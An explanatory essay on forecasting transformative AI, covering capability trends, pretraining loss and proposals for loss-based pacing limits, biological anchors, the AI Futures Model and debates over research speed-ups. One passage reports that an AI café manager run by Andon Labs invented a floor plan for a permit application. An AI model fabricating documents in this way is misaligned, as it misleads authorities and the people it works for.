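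Time horizons cover a narrow set of skills. The broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends in the ECI, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and a coding test called WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well they predicted the later data.

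Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on these conditions in training, though it also has too little early data to show a change clearly. Overall, two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 with a jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Epoch AI cautioned that the accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, so they may overstate how general the speed-up is.

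The faster trend may not last. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. At first this took little computing power compared with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that companies got a one-time boost by quickly raising reinforcement learning to the scale of pretraining. Once the two use equal computing power, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total supply. On this view, the boost moves the old trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, though the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no sign of one yet.

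A few months of data can make a lasting speed-up look like a single jump. When Anthropic released Mythos, its internal version of the ECI showed six months' worth of progress in three months. Progress then seemed to return to the old pace for two months, and in July Wiblin concluded that Mythos was probably a single jump from an unusually large model. But in November METR reported that the pace had doubled. Cotra explains that this was measured on the same index over the year to October 2026, so the faster progress had lasted. METR attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI's help with research, though much of the evidence is missing from the public report.

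### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a measure of progress that companies normally keep secret. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, we look up the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment (a "token") that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

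Loss = −[ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>] / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to the two correct tokens, its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8, which is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice among 2.8 equally likely options.

OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year before that date and about 14% a year after it. Other ways of fitting the trend show loss falling four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open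 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Some of this acceleration is probably OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. Anthropic's record fits that explanation. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

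The ECI and METR's own capability index show no matching break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which can raise test scores without changing the loss. Measurement problems may also contribute, since OpenAI's sample was small and its models have not all divided text into tokens the same way, which affects the average.

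We could not predict when AGI will arrive even from a perfect record of loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

OpenAI wants to use loss, which measures a model's prediction error, to control the pace of AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict data, so developers should track prediction directly. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with Pachocki's measure as the suggested yardstick, according to The Next Web's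 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A limit on loss has an advantage over a cap on computing power because it also counts gains from better algorithms.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability scale. That difference is slightly larger than the one between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5. A limit on loss alone would therefore have let o3 through, and Kaplan feared that such a limit would push companies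 towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

### What the trends leave out

METR's human completion times come from people new to the code. Wiblin thinks an employee who knows the code well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. The scoring can also be lenient. *Are LLMs not getting better?* discusses METR data in which the 50% horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8 minutes when success meant code good enough to merge into a project.

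If such a gap stays at a constant ratio, it delays the date on which AI reaches a given level but does not change the pace:

| Stricter requirement | Horizon shrinks by a factor of | Delay at a 4-month doubling time | Delay at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% | 5 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Code good enough to merge | 6 | 11 months | 19 months |
| Comparison with an employee who knows the code (extreme case) | 10 | 13 months | 23 months |

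These delays are short compared with the decades between some survey forecasts, but they would keep growing if AI improved more slowly on the stricter test. *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that merge rates had not improved since early 2025, which would mean that progress on that test has been slower. Programmers' experience suggests otherwise, since many found in December 2025 that they could at last hand whole projects to AI.

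Work with no quick, clear sign of success is a harder problem, because companies can't easily train AI on it. OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 professions, including estate agents and financial advisers, but its tasks are still well specified. In September 2025, the best models beat human professionals on it about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AIs, which may have favoured AI answers, although AI graders had preferred the human work less than a year before.

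Results are much worse when the AI has to work out what needs doing. AA-Briefcase gives models a month's worth of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands. Fable 5, the best performer in July, met every requirement on only about 3% of tasks.

Andon Labs put AI in charge of real businesses. The AI manager of its café in Stockholm hired two baristas and obtained supplies, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them and invented a floor plan for a permit application. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone prove little. The lack of long-term planning at the shop is more informative, because tests of short, well-defined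 tasks would miss it.

Newer models have not closed the gap. In its November measurements, METR asked AI to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

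AI is clearly improving at open-ended work, but Wiblin knows of no test that can show whether the gap between its performance on that work and on well-specified tasks is narrowing or widening. If skills learned from checkable problems carry over strongly to open-ended work, more of the same training might be enough. If they don't, AI could become superhuman at programming but remain mediocre at management for years.

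In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". He thought existing trends were consistent with its arrival in one to four years, which is a weaker claim than saying they predict it. The best evidence for a later date is now AI's poor record on open-ended work, but nobody has measured performance on such work well enough to extrapolate from it.

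## Models that turn trends into dates

A trend gives a date only if we know what level it has to reach. Nobody knows how much computing power transformative AI needs, or how capable an AI must be before a company would rather lose its engineers than the AI. Forecasters who build models must therefore estimate this threshold as well as how fast AI is approaching it. The best-known model of the early 2020s based its threshold on biology, and later ones base theirs on how useful AI has already become.

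### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and then when someone could afford that much. No such model existed to measure, so she based the computation estimate on comparisons with six quantities from nature.

The simplest is the lifetime anchor, the computation a human brain performs while its owner grows up. Cotra put the brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and the time to reach peak productivity at about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 32 years:

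10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft II. Machines need far more examples than children do, so Cotra centred this estimate a thousand times higher, at 10<sup>27</sup>.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation performed by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that 10<sup>21</sup> creatures were alive at any time, each performing about as much computation as a tiny worm, 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second. Together they perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, or 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.

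Three more anchors assume a neural network that uses ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for each second of experience. Its training cost is

Training FLOP = F × H × N

where F is the computation per second of experience, H is the number of seconds of experience in each training example, and N is the number of examples. With 32-second examples and 22 trillion of them, the cost is about 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. If the model can learn to plan only from examples that last months or years, the cost rises to around 10<sup>38</sup>. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor also uses long examples, but it assumes that training has to set only as many numbers as there are bytes in the human genome, about 750 million.

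| Anchor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% |
| Neural network, examples of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | 10% |
| Neural network, examples of hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, examples of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | 10% |
| More computation than any anchor implies | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgments. She also ruled out any compute requirement below AlphaStar's and lowered the probability of those up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, because companies would probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little compute.

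To get dates, Cotra projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount a company would spend on one training run. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) later summarised the result as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

### Does the brain tell us anything?

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejected the whole approach. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. AIs use energy differently from brains, and in Yudkowsky's view "they'll also consume computations in a very different way from brains". The computation AGI needs depends on how much people know about building it, and nobody can graph that knowledge. This knowledge tends to grow, so an estimate of the computation needed based on today's methods will probably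 be too high.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report is most useful as a soft upper bound. If brute-force training of a brain-sized network would work, somebody should have transformative AI by roughly the time such training is affordable, whether by that route or a cheaper one. Cotra had made the same point in the report, but she still treated her dates as central estimates because a shortage of data or slow regulatory approval could cause delays that the model left out. Karnofsky also accepted that the report gives no reason to abandon a shorter timeline held on other grounds.

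The bound holds only if the brute-force route works. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since improved far beyond that level, so Karnofsky was closer to right on this point, though Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error.

### What went wrong

Cotra revised her own forecast in August 2022 to a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her main reason was that she now thought an AI would need only to automate most AI research, rather than do almost everything a remote worker does, since the resulting systems could soon do the rest. She had also underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

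That last error hardly matters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and growth at that pace makes up a tenfold shortfall in less than two years. An error in the growth rate is much more serious because it compounds. The actual rate was 10.7-fold a year, so after five years effective compute had grown about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold.

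Roughly three-quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear scores. Later research found the opposite, with faster gains on hard tasks at the frontier. Cotra acknowledged the weakness in her report, writing, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

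A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* reported in 2022 that newer data suggested algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, also expected faster algorithmic progress and reached a median of 2030 or earlier for AGI. He criticised the bio anchors model for using single values for its most important inputs, which made its range of dates too narrow.

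The model's odd biological comparisons distorted its forecast less than critics expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, the date barely changes if we drop every anchor except the brain-like network trained on tasks of hours to days. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI's help with research, gave a median of 2043. Replacing its guessed growth rates with measured ones moves that to 2030. This is encouraging for the method, but it does not confirm the new date, because the threshold that AI must reach is still a guess.

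### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, doesn't rely on biology. It simulates the growth of effective compute and estimates when there will be enough for an Automated Coder. The forecasters at first based that requirement on time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. The project reported that in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

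Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to set the requirement in August. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track the extra speed, uplift minus 1, and assume that it grows exponentially. In the simple version,

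Months to go = D × log<sub>2</sub>[(U<sub>needed</sub> − 1) / (U<sub>now</sub> − 1)]

where D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 now, 20 needed, and a doubling time of 5 months. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
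|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |

The low figure, 1.04, comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks its result is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The high figure comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, whose answers averaged 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research work, which presumably implies a higher figure for coding alone.

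Anthropic's surveys also suggest rapid growth, with uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of the company's long-run trend. The growth rate is still right if staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, but it is too high if growing enthusiasm makes them exaggerate more each month.

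The disagreement over whether today's uplift is 1.04 or 2 moves the date by only about two years, even though an uplift of 2 means 25 times as much extra speed. Doubling the doubling time has almost the same effect. The larger risk is that growth stops being exponential, for instance if AI quickly takes over the coding that is easy to check and then makes slow progress on the rest.

### The forecasters' own dates

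Each author combined the three methods and adjusted the result for what the model leaves out.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland pushed his date back to allow for errors nobody has found and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment before, when his model for *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger coding milestone and he said 2030,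 which he now thinks was closer.

All these dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. This assumption was not stated clearly until August. Anyone who expects regulation, or the kind of agreement that AI company employees called for in July, should expect later dates.

The forecasts have also moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its authors' median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. By spring, both had moved about a year and a half earlier, after faster progress in coding. The authors had considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later from the start,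 although newspapers reported the 2025 shift as a retreat from a prediction of 2027.

### Checking reality against a story

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate coding by early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. Its detail makes it easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measurable prediction with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July and put it at 70% to 90% by August. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

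The scenario predicted 2025 revenue of $18 billion for a company like OpenAI, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. Coding uplift was well behind the scenario's pace, mostly because the authors have since lowered their estimate of where it started. The passages on mid-2026 were less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and American companies had not secured their systems against sophisticated criminals.

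A single pace figure depends on judgments about which predictions to grade and how to average them. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The August figure also leaves out some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the apparent improvement may come from grading a different set. Even if a scenario stays on schedule for two years, that doesn't necessarily make its most dramatic step, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, more likely.

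### Does automating research speed it up?

That leap depends on a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in research. Staff must still check the AI's code, and even if AI fully automated one part of the work, the other parts would limit the overall pace. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 20 times as fast. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/20 = 0.525 of the original time, so research goes only about 1.9 times as fast.

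Chips are another bottleneck, because a thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments. The AI Futures Model now allows for part of this problem. An earlier version mistakenly left out the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms can help with research, and correcting this made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

Ideas also become harder to find. Suppose doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the research that AI can do, but the next doubling of efficiency takes k times as much research, and so k/2 times as long. If k is below 2, each doubling is quicker than the one before and progress explodes, while if k is above 2, progress slows down. A shortage of chips lowers this threshold. If twice as much AI labour yields only 1.4 times as much research, k has to be below 1.4 for progress to explode.

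A small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The participants then estimated the chance again, supposing that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Most participants evidently thought that AI could become an excellent researcher without tripling the pace of progress by 2029.

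Events since then suggest a real but limited effect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises its author's forecast for progress in 2026 from slightly slower than in 2025 to decidedly faster, partly because more useful AI speeds up research. METR's November estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before also supports a real effect. Greenblatt's labour uplift of 1.7 can't easily explain a doubling by itself, especially if chips are scarce, so either the uplift has risen since the summer or something else contributed. Whether the effect will grow depends on k, which nobody has measured very precisely for frontier AI.

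### The case for decades

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely, because research needs experiments and data as well as thought. He also thought AI still lacks many abilities that people hardly notice in themselves, such as staying coherent over a long project. Past advances took huge increases in computing power, which can't continue at the same pace for much longer.

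The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that developers must still turn better AI methods into useful products, and people must then adopt those products. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and hospitals or courts will not hand over important decisions as soon as a model passes a test.

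Part of Erdil's case has held up poorly. In a 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, he described a future in which single AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year after a decade. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, so at least one of them passed $30 billion in under three years. His argument about computing power has held up better, since chip supply has grown more slowly and AI still struggles with open-ended work.

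Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for transformative AI but weak for the Automated Coder, because AI companies don't need a regulator's permission to let AI write their code and have strong reasons to reorganise around it. A feedback loop could therefore run inside a few companies while most of the economy changed slowly. The loop might also produce systems that make adoption easier elsewhere, though they could not remove the need for clinical trials or new laws.

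A forecaster can give weight to each of these views. Lifland expects an Automated Coder by about 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it will arrive after October 2070, even if nobody tries to slow AI down.
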